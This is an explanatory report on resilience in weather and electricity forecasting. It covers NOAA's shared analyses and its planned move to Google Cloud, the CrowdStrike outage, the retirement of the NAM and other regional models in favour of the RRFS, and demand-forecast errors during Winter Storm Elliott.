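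Studies of other instruments suggest that the effect can be large in some locations. In a briefing on its supercomputers, NOAA (2022) credited data from hurricane-hunter aircraft with improving intensity forecasts by 15 to 20%. Those aircraft fly into storms over the ocean, where there are few other measurements. A single balloon over land, with weather stations and airliners nearby, probably matters less on most days.

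### Why the older model gives no cover

If a gap in the observations leaves a hurricane 100 km too far west in the analysis, the learned model and the physics-based one will both start it in the wrong place. Both may then forecast landfall roughly 100 km from where it happens. Because the two forecasts will agree, the duty forecaster might be convinced that the position is right. Frolov and colleagues describe how NOAA's demonstration version of its learned model started from the same GFS analysis as the physics-based forecast. The AIFS likewise depends on ECMWF's 4D-Var analysis.

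Because the analysis also draws on earlier observations, losing one satellite for an afternoon shouldn't ruin a forecast. Bad data can do more harm than missing data if they pass the centre's quality checks. Researchers have shown that deliberately altered observations can mislead learned weather models, so a service also has to guard against tampering.

To get some protection, a service needs information that reaches it by another route. Radar shows where rain is falling now, and a river gauge shows how high the water is, regardless of errors in the global analysis. These observations can support a flood warning for the next few hours but can't replace a forecast four days ahead.

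Even local instruments may send their data through a shared system. NOAA also buys measurements from non-federal stations, balloons, aircraft and radars. GovCon Wire reports that the contractor will deliver them through a commercial cloud system, which feeds several of NOAA's own data systems. A fault in the cloud system could cut off data from thousands of otherwise independent instruments at once. A flood agency that reads its own gauges over its own radio link would still receive those readings.

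Another country's analysis is a better substitute for longer forecasts. It comes from different computers and a different assimilation system, so it should still be available if the home system fails, but it probably uses many of the same satellites. Foreign satellites can help if those are lost. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) explains that the long-running sea-ice record, which had relied mostly on DMSP satellites, switched to a Japanese satellite in 2025.

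NOAA is also trying commercial suppliers. It has awarded about $7.3 million to Tomorrow.io and $2.7 million to Weather Stream for microwave sounder data. Both contracts start in 2026. NOAA wants to test how much the data improve forecasts before committing to regular purchases, and describes the data as an addition to those from government satellites.

Human judgement also helps, provided the forecaster has information besides the models' output. For example, a forecaster who sees on a satellite image that the storm is east of its position in the analysis has a reason to distrust both forecasts that the forecasts alone wouldn't provide.

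### From two supercomputers to Google Cloud

NOAA runs its operational models on two supercomputers, Dogwood in Manassas, Virginia, and Cactus in Phoenix, Arizona. They are identical so that either can take over from the other. Until June 2022 the agency used machines in Virginia and Florida, and it moved partly because a single event on the East Coast could have hit both. Dogwood and Cactus could still fail together, because a software fault could affect two identical machines and one contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, runs them both.

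In July 2026 NOAA announced that it would move this work to Google Cloud. It plans to transfer its operations, including the GFS and GEFS, through early 2027 and finish by December 2027. In late October it was still working out how to make the transition, according to *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026).

The Weather Service's main reason for moving to cloud supercomputing is flexibility. David Michaud, who directs its central operations, explained in FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* that AI and physics-based models need very different amounts and kinds of computing. An agency that buys a supercomputer has to guess the balance between them years ahead. Renting lets it change that balance later and add capacity during a bad hurricane season.

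NOAA argues that the move will make its forecasts more resilient, with "fewer and shorter periods of downtime". This is plausible, because a large cloud company has spare machines and engineers on duty all night, and can replace a broken server faster than an agency that has to order one. But NOAA gives no figure for its current downtime and no target for the new system, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

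ECMWF instead runs its forecasts on its own supercomputers in Bologna, where it can guarantee them computing time, although it also offers cloud services. Michael Hawkins, its head of computing systems, argues in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026) that a weather service can't treat computing as a "best-effort resource". He also wants to keep the machines under European control.

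Forecasts can share a point of failure even when a forecasting centre owns its computers. ECMWF's supercomputers and cloud services are both at its Bologna data centre, and member states use a quarter of the supercomputing capacity, partly for their own regional forecasts. A serious fault in Bologna could therefore leave a country without both its European forecast and its national one on the same day.

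### What NOAA hasn't said about its backup

A cloud company groups its data centres into regions, each in a different area. NOAA would need computing capacity in two regions far apart to match the protection it gets from Virginia and Arizona. It would also need to reserve that capacity in advance, because if one region failed, many other customers would be looking for machines in the other at the same time.

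In their announcements, neither NOAA nor Google mentions a second region, a second provider or how NOAA could leave Google, and officials don't raise these points in their interviews with FedScoop. Both organizations call Google the "primary" provider, which leaves room for another, but they name none. The contract may well cover all three points, since NOAA insisted on a matching pair of machines last time, and the agency could easily publish the answer.

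Switching providers should at least be technically possible for NOAA. Mitchell (2026), in *Modernizing the skies*, names the main processors as AMD's EPYC series, which other companies also sell and rent. But NOAA would have to find enough capacity elsewhere, then install and test its models there, which could take months. A second provider helps in an emergency only if NOAA has done that work beforehand and keeps both versions up to date.

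The old supercomputers could serve as a backup for a while. According to NOAA's *Increased computing power will enable a significant upgrade*, General Dynamics' contract began in February 2020 and runs for eight years, with an optional two-year renewal. If the eight years run from the award, the contract will end only about two months after NOAA plans to finish the move. Renewing it would give the agency until early 2030 to see how the cloud system performs in real storms. But NOAA would have to pay for both systems, and Michaud describes the old equipment as expiring.

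### One company in several roles

The AIGFS, which NOAA built from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, and the physics-based GFS both currently run on Dogwood and Cactus, so an outage at Google wouldn't stop them. Once the move is complete, such an outage could stop both the main model and its fallback, because they would run in the same place. The risk would be the same if NOAA had built its learned model from another company's design.

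NOAA built the AIGFS from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, so a design flaw in GraphCast may have passed into it. NOAA also depends partly on Google's researchers for improvements, which could weaken its position in a dispute with the company over the price of computing. The National Hurricane Center uses DeepMind's hurricane model too, and NOAA adopted Google's email and document software in 2011. If a fault affected all of these services, staff would lose both their forecasts and the tools they normally use to organise a response.

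Adding more suppliers helps only if one can do another's job. Amazon won a contract to move NOAA's environmental data archive to Amazon's cloud, according to ExecutiveGov's *NOAA Considering FY27 Cloud Migration/Modernization Effort* (2026). This makes NOAA less reliant on Google in general, but Amazon won't run the GFS if Google can't. A task that needs two suppliers, each working 99.9% of the time, fails about twice as often as a task that needs one. If either supplier could do the whole task, and they failed independently, the task would fail once in a million attempts.

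Local forecast offices, the last step of the chain, are also moving to the cloud. Ocean News' *NOAA’s National Weather Service Eyes the Cloud for Next-Gen Applications* describes new cloud-based tools for the 122 offices, which will let staff work from a laptop elsewhere. A forecaster whose office has flooded could then keep issuing warnings, but a fault in the shared system could stop many offices at once.

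Countries' use of different computing suppliers offers some protection that no single agency has to arrange. The Met Office has moved its forecasts to a supercomputer run by Microsoft, after running it alongside the old one for more than a month. NOAA uses Google and ECMWF has its own machines, so a failure at one supplier should leave the other two centres working. If all three used the same cloud company, a failure there might leave an American forecaster without the British forecast as well as the American one.

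### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The file was for Falcon, its software that watches for attacks. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system so that malicious programs can't easily switch it off.

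According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the new file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when the program had supplied only 20. When it looked for the last one, Falcon tried to read memory it shouldn't have. Windows shuts down the whole computer when a program in its core does this. Many machines restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mistake, and the company had sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

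The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Many machines also needed a separate key to unlock the disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of these devices belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A weather service that runs its models four times a day would miss 20 forecasts in an outage of that length.

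The faulty file could have crashed the Windows computers on which forecasters and flood agencies read results, but not the weather supercomputers, which run Linux. The way the fault spread is still relevant to forecasting. A spare computer in another city was no help if it was switched on and received the same file. Some customers had set the Falcon software to stay one version behind, but that setting didn't apply to these small files, so their computers crashed too.

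A second Google region could fail in the same way if Google sent a faulty update to both regions at once. NOAA could ask Google to update one region a day before the other. The first region would then produce four rounds of forecasts on the new software before the second was updated.

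## How a national weather service retires a model

On 3 November 2026, the US National Weather Service permanently switched off most of its older regional forecasting systems and replaced them with the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS). The RRFS is a physics-based model, like the ones it replaced, but the switch still shows how a large service retires a model and which steps would have to change if the replacement were a learned model.

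Regional models cover one part of the world in finer detail than a global model such as the GFS. American forecasters use them to predict thunderstorms, snow and wind over the next few days. The Weather Service had built up several of these models over the years.

| System | What it produces | Last major upgrade | Since 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---|
| North American Mesoscale model (NAM) | Single forecasts to 84 hours | 2017 | Off |
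| Short-Range Ensemble Forecast (SREF) | Ensemble on a coarser grid | 2015 | Off |
| High-Resolution Window (HiresW) | Single forecasts on a fine grid | 2021 | Off, except for Guam |
| High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) | Ensemble drawn from fine-grid models | 2021 | Off |
| High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) and Rapid Refresh (RAP) | Forecasts updated every hour | 2020 | Still running |

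The RRFS covers North America on a 3 km grid and makes a new forecast every hour. Four times a day, it forecasts 84 hours ahead, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026). NOAA gives seven days in its launch announcement, which is twice as long and probably a mistake. An ensemble version, the REFS, forecasts 60 hours ahead.

### The case for fewer models

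Pyle explained the retirements to users in June 2026, in *RRFS/REFS Webinar*. The HiresW, the HRRR and the highest-resolution version of the NAM all covered similar areas at about 3 km. Maintaining several systems that did much the same job was expensive and slowed the development of anything new. Moving the old systems to new computers was also "a huge concern". NOAA planned to start shifting its operations to Google Cloud within months, and would have had to adapt and test each model it kept.

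Staffing was another constraint. The HREF combined models with different *dynamical cores*, the part of a model that solves the equations for the motion of the air. In its *Webinar Notes* (2026), the National Weather Service says that each core needs its own staff and expertise. Jacob Carley, who leads the team that puts NOAA's models into operation, said in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that physics-based models need "a lot of different scientists", including people who understand how clouds work.

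The old models had well-known faults too. The NAM often forecast too much rain and made hurricanes look far stronger than they were, according to WLRN's *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*. In Wasatch Weather Weenies' *RRFS to Become Operational August 31, 2026* (2026), an experienced weather blogger listed the systems due to be retired and wrote, "I won't be sad to see any of these go."

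By then the older models were also poor fallbacks. The SREF had gone 11 years without a major upgrade, and forecasters are unlikely to trust a neglected model when its successor fails.

Retiring the models won't necessarily save money. When a user asked whether the freed computing power would allow a larger REFS, the Weather Service replied that it had already allocated that capacity to other work.

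### More forecasts from fewer models

Over the mainland United States, the HREF had 10 members and the REFS has 14. Twelve of the 14 are RRFS forecasts, six of them the latest and six from six hours earlier. The other two come from the HRRR. For Hawaii and Puerto Rico, the number of members rises from 6 to 12, but all 12 come from the RRFS.

The developers vary the starting conditions and the formulas for clouds and near-surface air, but all the members share a core, and any error in it will affect all of them. NOAA's evaluation in 2025 found that the REFS was more *underdispersed* than the HREF for many variables, meaning that its members' forecasts were too similar and the real weather fell outside their range too often. An emergency manager would get overconfident probabilities as a result. The evaluation doesn't show that the single core caused this, and the Weather Service says the REFS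 is largely as good as the HREF or better.

Hawaii and Puerto Rico have lost more of their backup than the mainland has. If the RRFS fails, a forecaster in Virginia can turn to the HRRR, but the HRRR doesn't cover the islands. Forecasters there lost the NAM and the HiresW on the same day, and would have to fall back on a coarser global model.

Guam lies outside the area the RRFS covers, so the Weather Service kept the HiresW running there. The agency therefore still has to maintain part of a system it closed everywhere else.

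### A test of average skill

NOAA's *Legacy Model Retirement* describes the general procedure. The agency retires a system once its replacement has proved at least as good in forecast skill and product delivery. Before that, staff are supposed to find everything that depends on the old system and plan a transition for each product.

The test seems to have had some influence on NOAA's plans. NOAA first intended the RRFS to replace the HRRR and the RAP too, but dropped that idea in 2023. The HRRR will stay until a later version of the RRFS performs as well or better overall, possibly in 2028. Turner reports in *Update on NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh Forecast Models* that an experimental version of this later RRFS beat the HRRR in the spring trials of 2025 and 2026, which no other model had done since 2016. NOAA hasn't said that it kept the HRRR because of its performance, but that seems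 likely.

In the 2025 evaluation, the RRFS and REFS performed about as well as the retired models on most variables. The RRFS was good at placing severe storms and at identifying heavy rain up to three days ahead. But it sometimes forecast storms too early or too intense, and it predicted too much rain in heavy events. It also forecast low cloud and poor visibility too often, which matters to airports.

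Forecasters and researchers also compared the two ensembles in a five-week trial each spring, scoring severe weather forecasts out of 10 without knowing which system had made them. In 2026 the average scores for forecasts one day ahead all fell between 5.89 and 6.23, so neither ensemble was clearly better.

Delays gave the developers time to correct two faults. The model had made the Great Salt Lake and other western lakes too large, and it had made the air near the ground too moist in very dry places, which could hide a fire risk. The developers had already frozen the code when Turner presented his slides, but forecasts of sunlight reaching the ground were still off by 30 minutes.

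A more serious doubt concerns *cold-air damming*, in which a shallow layer of cold air gets trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachians. Rain falling through that layer can freeze on roads and power lines. The NAM forecast these events well. The Weather Service told users that the RRFS probably did worse, though it hadn't been comprehensively assessed on them. The agency made improving these forecasts a priority for future versions of the RRFS, then retired the NAM at the start of November, just before winter.

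A new model can pass any test based on overall performance by being slightly better on ordinary days, even if the old one was still the best guide to a particular hazard. The Weather Service could have used some computing capacity to keep the NAM running over the eastern states for one more winter, or at least measured the gap between the two models on that hazard before retiring the NAM.

### Sixteen months from proposal to switch

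In June 2025, the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model* (2025) gave users a month to comment and linked to lists of the products that would be discontinued. The proposal didn't include the SREF, but the agency had added it by May 2026, when *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) gave the first exact termination date.

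| Date of the plan | Start of the parallel data feed | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Not given | Early 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 July | 31 August |
| July 2026 | 11 August | 6 October |
| After 24 August 2026 | 12 August | 14 October |
| Final change | No further change found | 3 November |

The *parallel run* is the period when the old and new systems both run on live data. The National Weather Service had already delayed its public feed once, to 7 July, when a user at the June webinar asked whether a second delay would also delay the switch to the new system. In response to the feedback, the agency then announced new dates for both, with the feed starting on 11 August and the switch on 6 October.

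The reasons for the later delays are less clear. AWS's *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)*, a page about the model's public data, gives 14 October without an explanation. TheRadarGuy, a moderator on the weather site Windy's forum, later told users that the date had moved again to 3 November, which proved correct. Bad weather probably didn't cause that last delay, because under its rule for dangerous weather the agency postpones a switch only to the next suitable weekday.

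If the feed started on time, the delays gave users about twelve weeks to compare the systems instead of the eight in the July plan. The agency had promised at least 30 days and described this period as a test of whether the computer systems were stable. Thirty days is enough to check that files arrive and that software can read them, but not to learn how a model behaves in snow. Even twelve weeks from August included no winter.

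Several users had asked for a full warm season and a full cold season with both models. One objected to losing the NAM "cold turkey" after decades of learning to allow for its flaws. The Weather Service answered that it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to run and distribute both sets of forecasts at once. It had done so during the parallel run, so presumably it could spare the capacity for some weeks but not for a year.

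The agency also pointed out that it had published test forecasts from the RRFS for over a year. Users with the time and software could have compared the two models the previous winter, although the developers were still changing the RRFS.

Consultation improved the product. After the webinar, the Weather Service agreed to publish a coarser version of the forecast for all of North America, because users needed forecasts for areas far offshore. The full 3 km version was too large to distribute.

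### Switch-off day

The National Weather Service planned to start the RRFS and stop the old models on the same day, with the old ones ending at 12:00 UTC. If it expected dangerous weather, it would wait for the next weekday without any. This is a sensible precaution, since forecasters shouldn't have to get used to a new model or cope with missing data during a tornado outbreak.

The rule covers only the day itself, so it wouldn't apply to a fault that appears in the first ice storm of January. The July and August notices don't describe a way to turn the old models back on, though the agency may have internal plans for this.

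The old software would be hard for anyone else to revive. The Weather Service had put the source code online without support. It planned to remove the code when it retired the model, and then supply it only on request. Keeping the code costs little, but anyone using it as a fallback would also need suitable computers, live data in the right format and people who understood the program.

### Products that disappeared

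Pilots lost one of the most familiar products, the *winds-aloft* tables. US weather services had long issued these text tables of wind and temperature at set heights above particular places. Pilots used them to choose a cruising height and work out a flight's time and fuel needs. The tables for the mainland, Alaska and Hawaii used data from the NAM, so they ended with it on 3 November, as AVweb reported later that month.

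The Aviation Weather Center now directs pilots to its interactive maps, which it says are more detailed and updated more often. The maps show wind at 3,000-foot intervals up to 30,000 feet. The forecast may well be better than before, but pilots and flight-planning programs that relied on the text tables have to get the numbers another way.

The main text of the July retirement notice doesn't mention the winds-aloft tables. A pilot could have used them for years without knowing they came from the NAM, and so might have seen no reason to read a notice about its retirement. The agency may have warned pilots separately, but a list of a model's own outputs can easily omit this sort of dependency.

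The Weather Service also ended NAM MOS (Model Output Statistics), which used the NAM's past errors to correct its forecasts for individual places. The agency has no plans for an RRFS version and instead recommends the National Blend of Models, which combines and corrects several models, including the RRFS. One user complained that the blend doesn't show which model a number came from. This makes it harder to notice when a single model has gone wrong, even if the blended forecast is more accurate on most days.

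### Known faults and lost expertise

NOAA says in its retirement plan that users often resist a model's closure. Some of that resistance comes from habit. Audrey Shirley, a Florida meteorologist who had used the NAM throughout her career, told WLRN that its closure was "more of a sentimental loss", since the model had exaggerated rain and cloud. WLRN also notes that forecasters have dozens of other models to consult.

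Users can have good reasons to prefer a model with a worse score. Suppose the old model is always 3 degrees too warm in a certain valley. A local forecaster who knows this subtracts 3 and gets the temperature right. The new model is only 2 degrees out, but it is sometimes too warm and sometimes too cold. Its raw output is more accurate, yet the forecaster's forecasts get worse until someone finds a pattern in the new errors. Running both models side by side for longer gives people time to find it.

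The agency itself can also lose experience. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) warns that recent federal budget cuts have depleted modelling expertise at NOAA and among researchers across the country. It also describes federal agencies as slow to adopt AI models.

A shortage of modellers strengthens the case for maintaining fewer systems. It also makes retiring a model harder to reverse, because the people who could repair it may have left. NOAA could reduce this risk by having staff write down what they know about an old model's faults before it is retired, but this would take time from the same few experts.

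### If a learned model replaced the GFS

NOAA's published retirement plan has no such step. It replaces the current GFS with newer versions, and MeriTalk's *NOAA Moves Weather Prediction Supercomputing to Google Cloud* reports that the move to Google Cloud is meant to support improvements to both the GFS and its ensemble. ECMWF and the Met Office have also said they want to keep physics-based models alongside learned ones.

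Moving to the cloud could still make retirement more tempting. Switching off one model on a fixed supercomputer frees capacity but may not reduce the bill. If NOAA pays Google by usage, however, it will see what each run of the GFS costs.

A service can also stop upgrading a model without announcing its retirement, so a halt in upgrades would be an earlier warning than a closure notice. The SREF stayed in operation for more than a decade after its last major upgrade, and the HRRR and RAP are now frozen. If NOAA moved its developers from the GFS to learned models, the GFS would fall further behind them in forecast scores, and the eventual decision to close it would look easy.

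Replacing the GFS would have wider effects than replacing the NAM, because other models depend on the GFS. The RRFS covers only part of the globe, so it relies on the GFS to forecast the weather arriving at its edges, while its ensemble members use the GEFS. A learned replacement would have to supply every variable the RRFS needs at those edges, in enough detail. NOAA would also have to keep a forecast model for data assimilation, as explained earlier. NOAA's list of dependencies would therefore have to include other forecasting systems as well as the maps and tables people use.

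The skill test would also need to change for a learned model. The RRFS team could rerun a storm from May 2024 and compare the result with radar and with the older models. This test is fair for a learned model only if the storm is absent from its training data, because training adjusts the network to reproduce the storms in that data. Decades of past storms that could test a physics-based model may therefore be unusable for a learned one, unless its developers train another version without them.

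That leaves live weather as the main test, and that test takes time. A twelve-week parallel run has about a 2% chance of including an event that occurs once in ten years at a given place, and a full year has about a 10% chance. Pooling results from many places helps somewhat.

NOAA has made a good start on comparing the AIGFS with the GFS. The two have run side by side since December 2025, so forecasters have already had a longer comparison than NAM users got. But NOAA changed the AIGFS in July 2026, so the current version won't have a full year of live forecasts until July 2027.

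In June 2026 the National Weather Service added the AIGFS, its learned ensemble and the hybrid ensemble to its public verification website. *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) says the new pages score the models against both observations and analyses. When the agency proposed closing the NAM, it planned to remove the old models' verification graphics and to open the RRFS page only when that model launched. For a change as large as replacing the GFS, it should publish the old and new models' scores side by side before deciding, and keep the old model's scores up afterwards.

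Closing the GFS and GEFS on the day NOAA makes the learned models its main global system would be the hardest step to defend, because NOAA would then have no physics-based global forecast of its own to compare them with. When the RRFS started, the HRRR was still running beside it over most of the country, so forecasters there could check it against another detailed model. If a later change to the analysis degraded the learned forecasts, as happened at ECMWF, NOAA would need a working GFS and people who could run it, and the source code it supplies on request would not be enough.

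## Electricity demand, wind and solar forecasts

Grid operators cannot fall back on physical equations to forecast demand, as weather services can if a learned model fails, because no law of physics determines when millions of people turn up their heating. Old and new demand models both fit patterns to past consumption, so keeping an old one protects an operator against a software fault or a bad upgrade, but much less against conditions missing from both models' data.

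### From a forecast to running power stations

A grid operator first estimates how much of the next day's demand wind and solar farms won't meet. Software then finds the cheapest set of other power stations to supply the rest, given their running costs and start-up times, which is called *unit commitment*. Some stations also stand by or run below full output as *reserves*, in case a large plant fails or the forecast is too low. Staff at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies about 10 million people, also use a ten-day forecast to decide what power to buy a day ahead, as TVA (2023) explained after that winter's storm.

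Many operators aim to forecast demand with an error of no more than 3%. PJM runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. Early on 23 December 2022, it forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. the next day. Sotkiewicz, in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, puts the error at 8.62%, which implies that demand was about 131,000 MW. The forecast was therefore about 11,300 MW short, roughly the output of eleven large nuclear reactors. Even a 3% error would have been about 3,900 MW.

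If a demand forecast is too high, the operator pays for power stations it didn't need, but if it is too low, the grid may run short. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global (2023) that operators typically forecast on the high side for this reason.

A similar comparison of costs sets the amount of reserve. It is worth adding another megawatt of standby until:

chance of needing it = cost of standby / cost of a shortage

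If a megawatt of standby costs $20 an hour and a megawatt of blackout costs $10,000 an hour, the operator should accept a 0.2% chance of running short. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2% of demand, it needs reserves of about 5.8% of demand, or 7,500 MW on a grid the size of PJM's, plus more to cover failed power stations.

### Four ways to forecast demand

The simplest common method is regression, which fits a formula linking demand to temperature and the calendar. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid (NERC), describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) uses regression in its winter planning. TVA has a separate regression for each hour of the day, fitted to the previous three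 years of data. The inputs include the day of the week, holidays and temperatures in the region's five largest cities. They also include the average temperature over the past 72 hours, because buildings take time to cool down.

Three years of data may contain no severe cold. Suppose a region uses 80,000 MW at 15 °C and another 1,000 MW for each degree below that. Below −5 °C, demand rises by 1,500 MW per degree, because heat pumps can't keep up and electric backup heaters come on. Holidays normally reduce demand by 4,000 MW. If the data stop at −5 °C, the regression simply continues its old slope. For a holiday at −15 °C it gives:

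80,000 + 30 × 1,000 − 4,000 = 106,000 MW

If the cold also cancels the usual holiday drop, actual demand is 115,000 MW, and the forecast is 7.8% too low.

*Similar-day matching* averages the demand on past days with similar weather and calendar. Staff can easily check the result, but without further adjustment it can't exceed the highest demand on record. This method does have the upper limit that critics suspected in learned weather models. In the example, even an ordinary working day at −5 °C gives only 100,000 MW, which is 13% too low.

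A neural network can also fit combinations of conditions, such as wind that matters more on a cold evening than on a mild one. It may do better than regression on most days, but three winters contain only about 270 days, and very few of them are extreme. Outside the range of its data, its forecasts might continue the trend, flatten out or change in a less expected way, depending on the network's design.

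Operators also buy forecasts from several vendors and blend them or choose between them. In early 2023, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, used systems from General Electric and Enverus as well as its own. Some vendors have a large market share. According to Itron's director of forecasting, the company's software was used to forecast about 65% of peak demand across the nine main North American grid operators.

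### Winter Storm Elliott

The storm crossed the central and eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. The National Weather Service had warned on 14 December of severe cold. But the temperature fell unusually fast, by 23 °C in six hours in Charleston, West Virginia, and the coldest days were over the Christmas weekend.

The operators' demand forecasts were much too low. The table shows several that S&P Global collected, plus PJM's forecast for the morning of 24 December. MISO runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, and ERCOT runs it in most of Texas.

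| Operator and time | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Too low by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERCOT, peak on 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |
| MISO, peak on 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% |
| PJM, 8 a.m. on 24 December | 119,745 | about 131,000 | 8.6% |

SPP reported an error of 9%. FERC and NERC examined the forecasts that the eight eastern operators at the centre of the emergency made one to four days ahead of each of the two worst days. Only eight of these 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, and forecasts generally improved as the day approached.

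Many operators had few or no comparable days in their data. MISO found no December day in its records close to the expected temperatures. At one operator in the federal inquiry, temperatures were three standard deviations below normal December lows. Most operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, but it didn't. Homes with heat pumps added to demand, because they can draw up to four times as much power at −23 °C as at 0 °C. Few places in the Southeast got that cold (Chattanooga fell to about −14 °C), so the effect there was presumably smaller.

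A more accurate learned weather model would not have eliminated the errors in demand forecasts. Dan Woodfin, ERCOT's head of system operations, told its board that the cold came "deeper and quicker" than national weather models had forecast. But when some eastern operators reran their demand models with the actual temperatures, the results were still wrong.

New England's operator did forecast its peak accurately. A spokesman suggested this was because fewer homes there use electric heating and because the temperatures were probably less unusual for the region, so the operator's software had more relevant data.

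Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for FERC and the Texas regulator, objects to judging forecasts by their average error, because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". If forecast errors followed the bell curve used earlier to set reserves, with a typical error of 2%, a forecast would be 8.6% too low about once in 330 years, but PJM had errors of about that size on two consecutive days. FERC and NERC also found that some operators underestimated demand in four of the five severe cold events since 2011.

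### Frozen power stations and missing gas

Failing power stations probably did more damage than the bad forecasts. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generating capacity was unexpectedly out of action. Including plants that were already unavailable, the total passed 127,000 MW, or 18% of the capacity the eastern United States had counted on for the winter.

PJM's demand of 131,000 MW on the morning of 24 December was high for the date but below the 136,867 MW it had planned for in a normal winter. Its staff had also distrusted the forecast and scheduled more generation than demand and reserves turned out to require, according to a summary of PJM's own review in PA Environment Daily (2023). But PJM's winter plan had allowed for 16,500 MW of generator outages, and by 8 a.m. breakdowns had taken out about 46,000 MW. The outages beyond the plan were roughly 2.6 times the forecast error.

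Good forecasts didn't prevent emergencies elsewhere either. New England forecast its peak correctly but still declared a low-level energy emergency on the evening of 24 December, after losing more than 2,000 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of imports from Quebec. Santee Cooper in South Carolina and the Kentucky utility LG&E/KU had the smallest forecast errors of the eight eastern operators for that day, yet both had to cut off customers during the storm.

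FERC and NERC attribute 31% of the generator failures to freezing, 24% to fuel problems (mostly with natural gas) and 41% to mechanical or electrical faults. These faults became more frequent as it got colder. More than three-quarters of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the plants should have withstood according to their own documentation.

A low demand forecast can cause a power station to fail, because it leads operators to call on fewer gas plants in advance. Many plants hadn't arranged to buy fuel before the storm, and by the time an operator called on them, no gas was available. The official figures include these plants as generator failures, though an earlier call might have kept them running.

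At TVA, either the lost generation or the low demand forecast might have been enough to cause a blackout. TVA had lost more than 6,000 MW of generation by 10:31 a.m. on 23 December, when it cut off 1,500 MW of demand. If its forecast was about 10% too low, like the eastern average, demand was roughly 3,000 MW higher than forecast. An accurate forecast would have given TVA's staff more time to look for power, but its neighbours were running short too.

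### One weather forecast behind three

An operator has to cover *net demand*, which is total demand minus wind and solar output. It might buy its demand, wind and solar forecasts from three different vendors, but all three depend on a weather forecast, and they may all use the same one.

Wind power forecasts are very sensitive to errors in the predicted wind speed, because at moderate speeds a turbine's output rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed. If the forecast is 8 metres per second and the wind blows at 7, the turbine produces about a third less than expected. Solar output depends mainly on cloud and on whether snow is covering the panels.

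Suppose the typical errors are 2,000 MW for demand, 1,500 MW for wind and 1,000 MW for solar. If they are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error in net demand is:

√(2,000² + 1,500² + 1,000²) ≈ 2,700 MW

If one wrong weather forecast causes all three errors and they all push net demand in the same direction, they add up to 4,500 MW. Reserves based on the first figure would be 40% too small to cover that total. Errors that are individually harmless can add up to a shortage in this way, which is a different problem from two systems missing the same event, discussed earlier.

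When the same weather error affects both demand and wind forecasts, the two forecast errors sometimes offset each other. If a cold front arrives with more wind than expected, people use more heating but wind farms also produce more. An operator can't assume this will continue throughout a storm. In SPP's region, wind farms produced 17,900 MW on 22 December, when demand was also high, but only 2,700 MW by 6 p.m. on 24 December. SPP's staff also had to allow for turbines shutting down because of extreme cold or excessive wind.

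Operators should therefore ask each vendor which weather models it uses, since two vendors may both rely on ECMWF's forecasts. A better weather model can also make a demand model fitted to the old one less accurate, much as ECMWF's improved analysis did to its learned model. Suppose demand rises by 1,000 MW for each degree the temperature falls, and the old weather forecasts were always 2 degrees too cold. Switching to unbiased forecasts would make the demand forecast 2,000 MW too low until someone refitted the demand model.

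### ERCOT's backup forecast

ERCOT needed its second forecasting vendor in December 2022. An upgrade to its main forecasting system, supplied by Itron, had gone live on 6 December, about two weeks before the storm. According to ERCOT, the upgraded system subtracted the effect of holidays twice. In the example of the region at −15 °C, this error would remove another 4,000 MW from a forecast already 9,000 MW too low.

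Staff noticed the anomaly in the days before the storm. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) attributes most of the difference between forecast and actual demand to the upgrade. Itron disputed that its software was at fault. The company understood that ERCOT hadn't had time to test the new features thoroughly and had chosen to use other forecasts during the storm.

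ERCOT's backup models, from General Electric, kept forecasts coming. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, later said that they could use data from only one weather provider and produced larger errors than Itron's models would have if they had been working.

ERCOT could have kept the previous version of the Itron software running for the winter. It would have had the same limits in extreme cold, but not the new fault. After the storm, ERCOT planned to seek bids for an additional forecast from an outside vendor, although that vendor would also have to learn from Texans' past consumption.

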